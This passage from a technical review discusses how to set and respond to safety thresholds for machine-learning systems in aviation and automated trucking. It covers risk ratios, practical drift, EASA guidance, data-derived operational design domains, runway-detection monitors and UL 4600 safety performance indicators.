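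They give the new risk ratio as about 10, but that is the increase since the previous update. They define the ratio as the estimate compared with the approved baseline, so it should be about 15. This mistake could be dangerous in practice, because a team that compares each estimate only with the last one could accept five modest increases in a row, each by a factor of 1.49, and end up with more than seven times the approved risk.

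Denney and Pai do not say what risk ratio should ground the aircraft. They treat any value above 1 as an increase in risk, but chance alone will often push the ratio above 1, so exceeding 1 cannot be the trigger for stopping. They also suggest fitting a line to successive values of the ratio, which would be less sensitive to one bad week, but somebody still has to decide what slope is too steep.

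The slides by Denney and colleagues are more definite about the response. If the estimated accident probability exceeds the target, the operator should stop operating, reassess the risk and redesign the system or add new barriers. If it has risen but is still below the target, the operator can improve the weak barriers or accept the risk. If it has stayed the same or fallen, the design may be more conservative than necessary. In the taxiing example, the dusk estimate after the second change is 24 times the dusk target, so the aircraft should stop using the system in those conditions. Strictly applied, the rule would also require stopping at the baseline estimate of 1.6 per 100,000.

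The slides also contain a worrying rule for recalculating a threshold, which sets the limit at the number of failures expected from the current estimate. For a barrier that fails 25% of the time, the limit over the next 100 attempts would be 25, and an unchanged barrier would exceed it nearly half the time. If the barrier then fails 40 times, adding these to the eight failures in 32 tests gives a new failure rate of 48/132, or 36%, and a new limit of 36 in the next 100. The limit has loosened because the barrier got worse, much as the alarm at Bhopal was reset to match the warmer tank. The accident target is supposed to prevent this because it doesn't change with the estimates, but it works only if the risk model is right and someone recalculates the accident risk every time a barrier's limit moves.

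### Practical drift

Practical drift is the gradual departure of everyday operation from the approved baseline while everything seems to be going well. Each step has a sensible reason. For example, on a wide, dry runway in clear weather, leaving the network engaged a little longer may do no harm, and aircraft clear the runway sooner. When nothing bad follows, people stop regarding the change as a violation, and the next barrier becomes easier to relax. Denney and Pai compare drift to keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but generally raises the risk.

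An absence of accidents is weak evidence against drift. Even at 2.4 excursions per 10,000 operations, or 15 times the baseline, 1,000 dusk operations have a 79% chance of passing without one. In that case, the staff would see faster traffic and no accidents after the change.

Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift from environmental drift, such as worn runway markings. Environmental drift should appear in the estimates for the initiating events, and practical drift in the barrier counts. The same observation can affect both, as with the four failures in their example.

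The barrier counts can reveal practical drift only if the definition of a failure stays the same. Suppose the safety case requires the network to disengage within one second of a deviation, and the operator later changes the setting to three seconds (both times are invented). In four of the next ten operations, the network disengages after two and a half seconds. These count as failures under the original definition, and the estimated integrity falls to 0.714. If they were counted as successes under the new setting, the distribution would become Beta(34, 8), with a mean of 0.81, and the barrier would seem to have improved even though its requirement had been relaxed.

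Denney and Pai therefore insist that the metric should not change when the operating rule does. An operator may still legitimately relax some barriers, and their framework is meant to determine eventually which ones, though the 2024 paper concentrates on measuring the change in risk. If new tests show that three seconds is safe enough, the operator can revise the safety case, then adopt the new definition and start a new count against the revised case.

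### Rare accidents and the limits of field data

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets out the main objection to calculations of this kind. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

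The taxiing target is much less extreme. A fleet with 1,000 taxi operations a day would complete a million in under three years. But a small change in risk would still be hard to detect in the accident record. An operator would need roughly 2.7 million dusk operations to distinguish 1.6 from 2.4 excursions per 100,000 with about 5% false alarms and 10% misses, and between 40 and 65 aircraft would leave the runway during those operations.

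Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, points out that the objection is about proving safety before large-scale operation, not judging a fleet afterwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates. An intervention threshold has to work between these two stages, when the fleet is flying but its record is still short.

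Denney and Pai acknowledge the doubts about calculated probabilities for rare events, and offer the risk ratio as a partial answer. If the model gets every risk wrong by the same factor, the error cancels in the ratio. But the ratio does not correct for a cause that the model omits. For example, if the model leaves out runway intersections without a centreline, and aircraft start crossing more of them, the true risk will rise while the calculated ratio stays at 1.

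It is better to monitor events that happen often enough to count, such as obscured markings and barrier failures. A few dozen attempts can show that a barrier has become much worse, whatever the accident rate is. Estimating an accident probability from those counts still requires assumptions about how failures combine. Butler and Finelli were especially sceptical of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and the same doubt applies if fog can make both the network and the software meant to detect its errors fail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the aircraft, this favours an emergency brake that doesn't need the camera.

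The assessment before deployment may also be wrong, as *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argues, using the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Strigini (2025) illustrated the effect of this possibility in a workshop talk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but for the other 10% it is one in 100. Without further information, the risk of flying in a new model is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the certification was mistaken. Safe operation gradually reduces that doubt, so Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a managed rollout that limits the risk while early operation provides evidence for expanding it. For the taxiing aircraft, that would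 mean limiting the number of operations until the early ones had confirmed the assumptions.

Another weakness is the choice of a prior such as Beta(24, 8), which conservative Bayesian inference addresses. Assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, rather than a whole distribution, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied this approach to autonomous vehicles. Denney and Pai say they have not yet explored it.

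Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend it to a change in operating conditions. In their example, a vehicle has driven in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. The assessors are 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 per driving scenario in each period, and 90% confident that the summer period is no worse than the winter one. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, but that winter evidence replaces only about 120 summer scenarios.

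For the taxiing aircraft, this could justify applying some evidence from wet dusk operations to dry daylight. It would not help with a move to snow, because nobody could defend assuming that snow is no worse. The calculation also applies only if the vehicle has not changed, so it doesn't cover a relaxed barrier.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that records without the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. The perception failover can fail by disengaging the network needlessly, which causes a delay, or by leaving it engaged too long, which can put the aircraft off the runway. A log that records both as "failure" is of limited use for setting a safety threshold. Classifying failures can also be difficult. If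 the failover disengages the network and the aircraft stays on the runway, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from the data recorded before the intervention.

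## European aviation guidance and the detection of an exit

Denney and Pai calculated limits for an illustrative aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, wants anyone seeking approval for a machine-learning system to set such limits in advance. In Objective SA-03 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA asks applicants to define "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to guarantee that design assumptions hold".

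"Guarantee" is too strong. A threshold cannot keep an assumption true. It can only show, after some delay, that the assumption has probably failed.

For a camera system that finds the runway, one assumption might be that pictures taken in service resemble the training pictures. The metric could be the share of pictures whose brightness lies outside the training range. As invented figures, the target could be 2%, the threshold 5% and the evaluation period a month. The threshold is higher than the target because many ordinary months will come in slightly above 2%, and investigating each one would waste effort.

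Objective SA-02 requires the applicant to identify what data the system must record so that engineers can notice shrinking safety margins and check the design assumptions, especially those about the ODD. EASA wants the records to include near misses as well as accidents, to be protected against corruption, and to let engineers look for root causes. It also suggests repeating the original safety analysis with in-service data, much as Denney and Pai update their risk estimate.

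SA-03 lists four things to define, but not a response, a deadline, a decision-maker or a return condition. For aircraft, existing law supplies most of these. The company that holds the design approval collects data, and reports and investigates anything potentially unsafe. EASA then determines whether the condition is unsafe. If it is, EASA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that states what operators must do and by when. The company proposes the thresholds, but EASA can force a response. Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically trigger a directive, because EASA must first judge the condition unsafe.

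EASA suggests that aircraft designers could implement SA-03 in the same way as certification maintenance requirements, the scheduled checks that an aircraft's safety analysis depends on. Other parts of aviation still need their own guidance, although air traffic service providers must already specify monitoring criteria whenever they assess a change to their systems.

For now, EASA limits what can depend on these thresholds by not accepting machine-learning components that need either of the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment. Those levels apply to functions whose failure could have the most serious effects.

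### Rules still in preparation

Issue 02 is guidance, although EASA can use it in individual certification projects. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until August 12. The proposal adds techniques, including reinforcement learning, and covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. Alerts do not work when nobody is there to receive them. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, EASA addresses this partly through an independent oversight system that does the monitoring a human would otherwise do.

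EASA is developing binding rules separately, under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported a three-month consultation. The draft contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

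Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would incorporate this general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. In a status paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work, but did not list a second proposal.

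### Permitted weather, unfamiliar picture

EASA uses two terms for the operating envelope. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole AI-based system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers only the component that contains the machine-learning model. In road transport, ODD usually refers to the whole vehicle, so the term can mean different things in an aviation safety case and a road safety case.

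The distinction matters because the model's input is numbers from a sensor, not the weather or the altitude itself. Suppose an aircraft approaches a permitted runway at a permitted height in clear daylight, but the sun is low and straight ahead, and glare washes out half of the picture. Every condition a pilot would check is within the OD, but the picture may still be unlike anything in the training data.

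EASA expects different responses to the two kinds of exit. If the input is outside the ODD but the system is still inside its OD, other functions should take over from the model so that the component keeps behaving as intended. In the glare example, satellite navigation might supply the aircraft's position for a few seconds, and the crew might not need to do anything. If the system has left its OD, it can no longer perform its intended function, and EASA expects monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe. The user must therefore know that the system has reached its limit and what to do next.

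The alert also has to come early enough. Dario and colleagues' landing experiment covers approaches from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles before the runway. An airliner flying at 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, covers that distance in about 75 seconds. A crew warned at 3 nautical miles can break off the approach calmly, but an alert at 0.08 nautical miles comes two seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway.

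How hard it is to detect an exit depends on the input. EASA considers the boundary relatively simple to monitor when a handful of numbers describe the situation. Monitoring is much harder for images, video or language, for which EASA suggests out-of-distribution detection, meaning software that flags inputs unlike the training data. Two studies from 2026 cover one case each.

### Building an ODD from recorded data

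Experts usually write an ODD as a list of ranges, such as speed, altitude and visibility. This can miss limits on combinations of values. For example, an aircraft may fly at a certain low speed or at a certain high altitude, but not both at once. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes deriving the ODD from recorded operating states instead.

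Each recorded state becomes an anchor point. The researchers first merge near-duplicates, so that a thousand records of the same state count no more than one. A new state x then gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor i:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ)/wᵢₖ)²)

The index k runs over the measured quantities, such as speed and altitude, and wᵢₖ is the width of the anchor's influence along quantity k. A state that matches the anchor scores 1. A state that differs from the anchor in only one quantity scores 0.61 if the difference is one width and 0.14 if it is two.

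The affinity function combines the scores of all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Suppose two anchors are one width away from a new state, a third is two widths away, and the rest are too far away to matter. The affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.87, so several fairly close anchors support a state better than one does.

The data also determine the width of each anchor's influence. In well-covered regions the influence is wider, up to √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbouring anchors, or about 3.7 gaps for 622,110 anchors. An isolated anchor's influence is much narrower, which makes the method cautious where there are few records. If the anchor's nearest neighbour is five median gaps away along some quantity, its width along that quantity is about 8% of the maximum.

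Engineers can also supply states they know are outside the ODD. The software checks the affinity at each one and shrinks the most influential nearby anchors until the affinity falls below a cap. Someone has to choose that cap, because aviation's assurance levels do not prescribe one.

### Calibrating the membership limit

A state belongs to the ODD if its affinity is at least ζ, the membership limit. To set ζ, the engineers decide how many wrongly excluded cases they will tolerate, and hold back some valid records from the anchors.

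The usual form of this calibration is called split-conformal. With a budget of 10% and 99 held-out records, the engineers calculate the affinity of each record, sort the results and set ζ at the tenth lowest. If the next valid record comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below ζ.

The number has a derivation, which many thresholds lack. But the budget limits only how often the monitor rejects a valid state, not how often it accepts an invalid one. A monitor that accepted every state would meet any budget.

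The 10% is also an average over all records, so common conditions dominate it. If 5% of the records come from night flights, the limit could exclude every night flight and still stay within the 10%. An applicant who needs the system at night would have to hold back a separate set of night records and calibrate on it.

With a 10% false-alarm rate, a monitor that checked one state a second would reject about six valid states a minute on average, probably in clusters, since successive states resemble each other. That rate is too high for switching off a collision-avoidance system, but it might be acceptable for saving data for later review. The permitted rate therefore has to depend on the response, as with the two limits suggested for the taxiing aircraft's perception failover.

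### Results for collision avoidance

The researchers tried the method on ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Experimental versions use one neural network for vertical manoeuvres (VCAS) and another for horizontal ones (HCAS). Experts had already written down the permitted ranges, so the researchers could check the ODD built from data against them.

The test used a million artificial states for each network. Half came from the permitted ranges, extended by 10% so that some states would fall outside them. The other half were recorded states with random changes. The table gives the results with the limit calibrated for a 10% budget.

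| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Membership limit ζ | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Test states that were really permitted | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted states that were really permitted | over 99% | over 99% |
| Permitted states that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

When the method accepted a state, it was almost always right. But it rejected about 322,000 permitted states for VCAS and about 398,000 for HCAS, or 41% and 54% of all permitted states in the test. These rates can exceed the 10% budget because the budget applies only to new states that resemble the recorded ones, and the test included many states from parts of the permitted ranges that the recordings did not cover.

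Whether those rejections are errors depends on the purpose of the limit. The data-built ODD is far too small if it is meant to describe what experts permit, but it may be about right if it is meant to show where there is evidence. In that case, the applicant can learn from it that roughly half of the approved envelope has little recorded data behind it, which seems worth knowing before approval.

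The affinity method did well at excluding a gap in the data. The researchers removed one region from the VCAS records and tested points inside it. The simplest alternative, a convex hull, is the shape of a tight wrapping around all the remaining points. It wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in the gap, while the affinity method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once the researchers had labelled the region as excluded.

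They also propose using the affinity for graded warnings, because it falls smoothly as a state moves away from the anchors. The VCAS figures suggest that this would give little warning. Lowering the limit from 0.9923 to almost zero raised the share of accepted permitted states only from 59.2% to 63.3%, so few test states had an intermediate affinity. For HCAS the range was wider, from 46.1% to 65.5%. A designer would have to test on recorded flights whether the affinity declines early enough for someone to act.

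### Membership and danger

The researchers stress that their ODD shows where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes any dangerous states in the recordings and excludes harmless states that were never recorded. They regard the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case and leave it to other work to show that the system is safe within the boundary.

The landing study by Dario and colleagues shows how easily unwanted conditions get into a dataset. Its public training set contained 12,212 synthetic pictures of runways. The researchers checked the aircraft's position and attitude in each one and removed the 4,344 that were outside the permitted approach path, which left 7,868 for training. A monitor using a boundary drawn around the whole set would have accepted approaches in service that the specification rules out.

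The German researchers also did not test what happens when operating conditions drift away from the recorded ones. The calibration assumes that new valid records come from the same source as the held-out ones. Drift breaks this assumption, so the monitor may then reject far more than 10%.

That failure can serve as an indicator under SA-03. Suppose an airline samples 1,000 independent states a month. With a 10% budget, about 100 should fall outside the limit. If nothing has changed, the count will exceed 130 in only about one month in 1,000. A count of 180 would therefore be strong evidence that the traffic, sensors or routes have changed, even though any single rejection means little. States from the same flight are not independent, so the airline should take one state per flight or allow a wider margin.

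### What the landing monitors missed

Exits from validated conditions are harder to detect when the inputs are images, as EASA warned. In the landing experiment by Dario and colleagues, each of the three monitors, used alone, missed at least three quarters of the model's errors.

The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was on a permitted path, for example with a slope between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and a roll angle within 10 degrees of level. It therefore did not detect the artificial fog, extra brightness, blur and noise that the researchers added to the pictures. It gave each of the 33,180 degraded pictures the same result as the original.

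The out-of-distribution monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixels are. It flagged a picture if any of these was extreme compared with the training set, for instance in the outermost 1%. If the four tests were independent and each flagged 1% of normal pictures, together they would flag 3.9%.

This monitor checks a picture's overall look, not its content. A construction vehicle on the runway changes the brightness and saturation very little, so the picture would probably pass. A picture of a runway with unfamiliar markings would probably pass too, and the system could well encounter one because the training pictures came from only 22 runways. The monitor also cannot detect errors on pictures that appear normal in every respect, including those an attacker has altered too subtly for a person to notice.

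The remaining monitor was meant to catch those errors. During training, the researchers recorded the values in the model's last internal layer each time it correctly found a runway, and grouped them into ranges. In use, the monitor rejects a detection if its values fall outside all the ranges, so it misses errors that produce values within those ranges. Since it checks the values behind each detection, it also seems to have nothing to examine when the model finds no runway.

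Together, the three monitors rejected about 41% of all pictures (9.7% with errors and 31% without), so roughly one rejection in four caught an error. Of the pictures they let through, about 17% were wrong, compared with 20% before any monitoring. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have stopped errors on about 8% of the test set, so the monitors' 9.7% is a disappointing gain.

The result might look better in service, partly because the researchers were strict about what counted as finding the runway. The model draws a box around the runway, and the overlap between that box and the correct one had to be at least 70% of the area the two cover together. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width fails this test, though it would pass the more common 50% limit. Strictness makes sense for landing, but the false alarm rate depends partly on how the engineers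 define an error, so they should settle that definition before choosing a threshold.

### Distance from the training data as a trigger

When an input crosses a distance limit, the validation evidence may not apply to it. That is a good reason to hand the task to something whose evidence does apply, such as a conventional program or a pilot who can see the runway. It is a weaker reason to stop altogether, because the model may still handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and unfamiliarity alone doesn't show how likely an error is.

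In collision avoidance, switching off the network could be the worst response. Unusual encounters are under-represented in any recording, and some of them will be those in which two aircraft most need help. If the monitor switched off the network in every such encounter without a fallback, the pilots would lose its advice when they were in the most danger. How useful a distance limit is therefore depends on what takes over when the limit is exceeded.

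A short distance from the training data does little to justify trusting a system's output. EASA distinguishes between uncertainty from missing knowledge, which more data can reduce, and uncertainty from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, some of which will always remain. Distance gives some indication of missing knowledge, but even in a dense region of the training data, a sensor may be noisy or a training example wrongly labelled. Staying inside the distance limit therefore does not justify ignoring a rise in errors, and an operator needs a separate indicator that counts them.

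Engineers can tie distance to risk only by measuring errors. They could sort test cases into bands by affinity and compare the error rates. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases inside the limit and 30% outside, the limit separates good conditions from bad ones, and engineers can use the figures in a risk calculation like the one for the taxiing aircraft. If the rates are 1% and 1.2%, the limit mostly causes needless fallbacks. EASA already suggests something similar for the initial assessment, in which applicants look for regions of the ODD where errors cluster and propose limitations there. Those regions might be well inside the boundary.

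The return condition for such a limit also needs care. The German researchers consider it an advantage that an ODD built from data can grow as new data arrive. Suppose an airline starts flying a new route, the monitor rejects many of its states, and software adds those states to the anchors every night. Within a few weeks the alarms stop, although nobody has tested the system on the new route. The updates have moved the boundary to fit the drift, as happened with the temperature alarm at Bhopal. A safer rule would admit new anchors only after engineers had tested the model on them and whoever approved the original ODD had accepted the result. The researchers leave controlled, certifiable updates to the ODD for future work.

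## Automated trucks: linking each threshold to a safety claim

The distance limits proposed for aircraft mark where the recorded evidence ends, but crossing one does not show which part of the safety argument has failed. UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to link each threshold to a safety claim. Underwriters Laboratories issued the standard for light vehicles in April 2020 (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020, *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*), and at least one truck developer now uses it too.

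### What counts as an indicator

UL 4600 calls its indicators safety performance indicators (SPIs), and at first described them only as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who helped write the standard, worried that developers would apply the label to metrics with little bearing on safety, such as how smoothly a car takes corners. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, proposed a narrower definition, which the standard now uses. Under this definition, a metric counts as an SPI only if it is tied to both a threshold and a claim in the safety case.

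Crossing the threshold falsifies the claim, but staying within it is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can fail without its indicator crossing the threshold.

The threshold depends on the rest of the vehicle. Koopman and Kane say that whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on the other sensors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example, with illustrative figures, of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. After a small allowance for the limited data, their estimated miss rates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, at least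 two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

On those figures, even the worst sensor is good enough for a fairly demanding target. But if something such as wet snow blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails to brake about 11 times in 100,000. That is ten times as often, although each sensor's own miss rate has hardly changed. The claim that the sensors fail independently therefore needs its own indicator, such as a count of joint misses.

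Some SPIs make sense only across a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. If a fleet's true incident rate is exactly that, it has about a 10% chance of at least one incident over 10 million kilometres, and a 0.5% chance of two or more. One incident is therefore weak evidence against the claim, but a second would be hard to dismiss.

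### From a snowstorm to a safe stop

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, apply the idea to automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. Most of them work at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and one works for the research arm of the truck manufacturer TRATON. Their example is small and does not describe a real product. Its ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

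The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Loba and colleagues want developers to prevent such exits, but they consider some unavoidable because nobody can fully specify in advance what a truck will meet on a public road. Three claims support the top one: that the truck reads the conditions correctly, that it recognizes from those readings that it has left its ODD, and that it then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The table gives an indicator for each of these three claims. Loba and colleagues suggest the indicators for snowfall and the manoeuvre, but the indicator for recognizing an exit and all the thresholds are invented.

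| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The truck reads the conditions correctly | Share of heavy snowfall it fails to detect | 1% |
| It recognizes that it has left the ODD | Share of logged readings outside the ODD after which the software declares no exit | 0.1% |
| It then reaches a minimal risk condition | Share of minimal risk manoeuvres that fail | 2% |

If every indicator were exactly at its threshold, about 31 of every 1,000 exits into heavy snow would end without a safe stop. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often it snows and how dangerous it is for the truck to keep driving. Loba and colleagues do not quantify "unreasonable risk", so the lower thresholds cannot be determined from their example. To derive them, a developer would need an accident target like the one Denney and Pai had for the taxiing aircraft.

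### The missing claim

Loba and colleagues started from a general template for arguments about leaving an ODD. It contained the claims about reading the conditions and recognizing the exit, but no claim that the vehicle would then respond. A truck could have satisfied both claims and kept driving through a blizzard. The template omitted this claim even though its stated strategy was to argue from both monitoring and enforcing a response.

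The omission may be deliberate, since it illustrates how to extend a template. It is still a plausible mistake, because engineers who have spent years on detection can easily take the braking for granted. Under Koopman and Kane's definition, there can be no SPI for the manoeuvre without a claim about it, so a fleet could keep every indicator within its threshold while its trucks failed to stop. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, Koopman (2020) includes checking that fault responses work among the purposes of SPIs.

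Adding the claim for these trucks fixes only one safety case. Loba and colleagues therefore want developers to correct the template as well, so that the next project does not have the same gap. They call this correction a meta-structural update.

### Two numbers in each indicator

Counting how often a truck misses heavy snowfall requires a definition of "heavy". In an example about automated parking, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) classifies snow as heavy when visibility is below 0.5 kilometres and as moderate between 0.5 and 1 kilometre. The snowfall indicator therefore depends on two numbers, the 0.5 kilometre cutoff that defines heavy snow and the 1% limit on how often the truck may miss it, and a developer could loosen either one.

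Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use software to refine an ODD's limits from simulated drives. The resulting rules contradict each other. One excludes speeds above 43.8 km/h in certain light and visibility, but another allows speeds above 56.6 km/h in the same light and visibility if the rain is not too heavy. An engineer should check limits learned this way before tying a safety claim to them.

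In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) offer a way to decide which claims need a safety performance indicator (SPI). Reviewers rate how far they accept each low-level claim and how much information they have about it, and a formula converts the ratings into scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In their example of driving through roadworks, claims with an uncertainty above 0.2 need more work. A claim gets an SPI if only data from the road can settle it.

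One such claim, which scored 0.4 for uncertainty, is that the vehicle first detects an object early enough to avoid it. The SPI is the share of first detections that leave less than a minimum time before a collision. Laxman and colleagues give only placeholders for the minimum time and the permitted share, so their method, like Leveson's, helps to choose what to measure but not where to set the limit.

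Measuring the miss rate is also difficult, because a truck cannot count the times it failed to detect snow. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* describes the same difficulty with missed pedestrians. It suggests substitutes that the vehicle can measure, such as the perception software's uncertainty, or conditions that affect detection, such as time of day, weather and speed.

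For snow, a developer could find misses by comparing the trucks' logs with records from roadside weather stations. The trucks would need about 300 encounters with heavy snow, without a single miss, for the developer to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. A fleet in Texas might need many winters to have that many encounters. A truck that stopped for every flurry would never miss heavy snow, so the developer also needs an indicator for needless stops.

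### When stopping is dangerous

Needless stops matter because a truck standing on a motorway can itself cause a crash, and the weather that made it stop can also make it harder for other drivers to avoid it. Suppose heavy snow has cut visibility to 300 metres and the friction coefficient to 0.2, and the truck stops in its lane. A car comes up behind it at 120 km/h, too fast for the weather. The driver sees the truck from 300 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car travels 50 metres. By the braking formula used for the shuttle, the car needs another 283 metres to stop, or 333 metres in total, so it hits the truck.

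The American company Aurora developed driverless trucks for the route between Dallas and Houston. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), a truck with a fault will, if it can, leave the highway and stop at a preselected place on a frontage road instead of on the shoulder of a busy freeway. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues its journey. Once it has stopped, a remote specialist has to clear it to drive again, so the rule specifies both the condition for resuming and who has authority over it.

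However, driving eight kilometres to a better place to stop takes nearly ten minutes at 50 km/h, and the truck spends that time in conditions it isn't approved for or with a faulty part. Whether continuing is safer depends on what has gone wrong. A truck with a weak radar can probably drive slowly to the next exit, but a truck on ice perhaps should not.

Loba and colleagues would measure how often a triggered manoeuvre leads to a minimal risk condition, but this success rate might count a stop in a live lane the same as a stop on a frontage road. The indicator would be more useful if it also recorded where the truck stopped and how long it took to get there. In some conditions it is better to avoid needing the manoeuvre by keeping trucks off the road, as Aurora does when roads are icy.

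### Moving the threshold or changing the truck

When an indicator crosses its threshold, Loba and colleagues want the developer to look for the root cause and then choose between two kinds of response. One is to recalibrate by correcting the threshold or the assumption behind it, without changing the structure of the argument. They expect this to happen often early in commercial service, when many thresholds are still educated guesses.

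The alternative is a structural update, in which the developer changes the truck or its ODD and revises the argument to match. If trucks fail to detect heavy snow too often, the developer might fit different sensors or shrink the ODD, much as Waymo restricted its cars where flooding was likely. If manoeuvres fail too often, the developer needs to improve the manoeuvre itself.

One objection to recalibration is that a developer can end any breach by raising the limit. Suppose the trucks fail to detect 4% of heavy snowfall and the limit is 1%. Raising the limit to 5% would end the breach without improving detection. Bhopal's operators did this with their temperature alarm. Recalibration is also hard to reconcile with Koopman and Kane's view that a breach means the safety claim is false.

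Recalibration can still be justified. Suppose the safety case expected 1,000 exits into heavy snow a year across the fleet and accepted that 31 of them would end without a safe stop. A miss rate of 4% would raise that figure to 60. If weather records then show that such exits happen only 500 times a year, the figure falls to 30, so a 4% limit keeps the total within what the safety case allowed. The weather records, not the breach, justify changing the miss-rate limit, and the limit on the total stays the same. A harsh winter would make the calculation invalid, so the frequency of heavy snow now needs its own indicator.

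Loba and colleagues do not set out a test of this kind or say who may approve a recalibration. But they insist that the safety argument must never be invalid while the trucks are in service. That seems to require a restriction, such as keeping trucks at the depot when snow is forecast, until the developer knows the cause.

### Safeguards in the 2024 argument pattern

Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, hold that the use of SPIs needs its own argument. The top claim in that argument is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This requires the developer to define enough indicators, collect and analyse breaches in time, and respond adequately. Every breach needs a root-cause analysis. Responses range from lowering speeds to closing off certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. The time allowed for a response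 depends on the fleet's size and how much the risk has risen.

Much of the pattern comes from UL 4600, and parts of the standard make it harder to recalibrate thresholds quietly. Developers may not rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm that later occurred, and using the results to correct those indicators. If a developer relaxed the snow threshold and crashes in snow then rose, the comparison should expose the mistake. Developers must also record which version of the system each measurement came from, so that they cannot use data from an old version to support a new one unnoticed.

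Ratiu and colleagues then list 11 ways in which their own argument could fail. For instance, the response might come too late, or the safety case might be too large to cover with indicators. To detect such failures, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which track how well the monitoring itself is working. One gives a warning when an indicator is breached again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach, a sign that they can no longer keep up. Another tracks breaches whose cause nobody could find.

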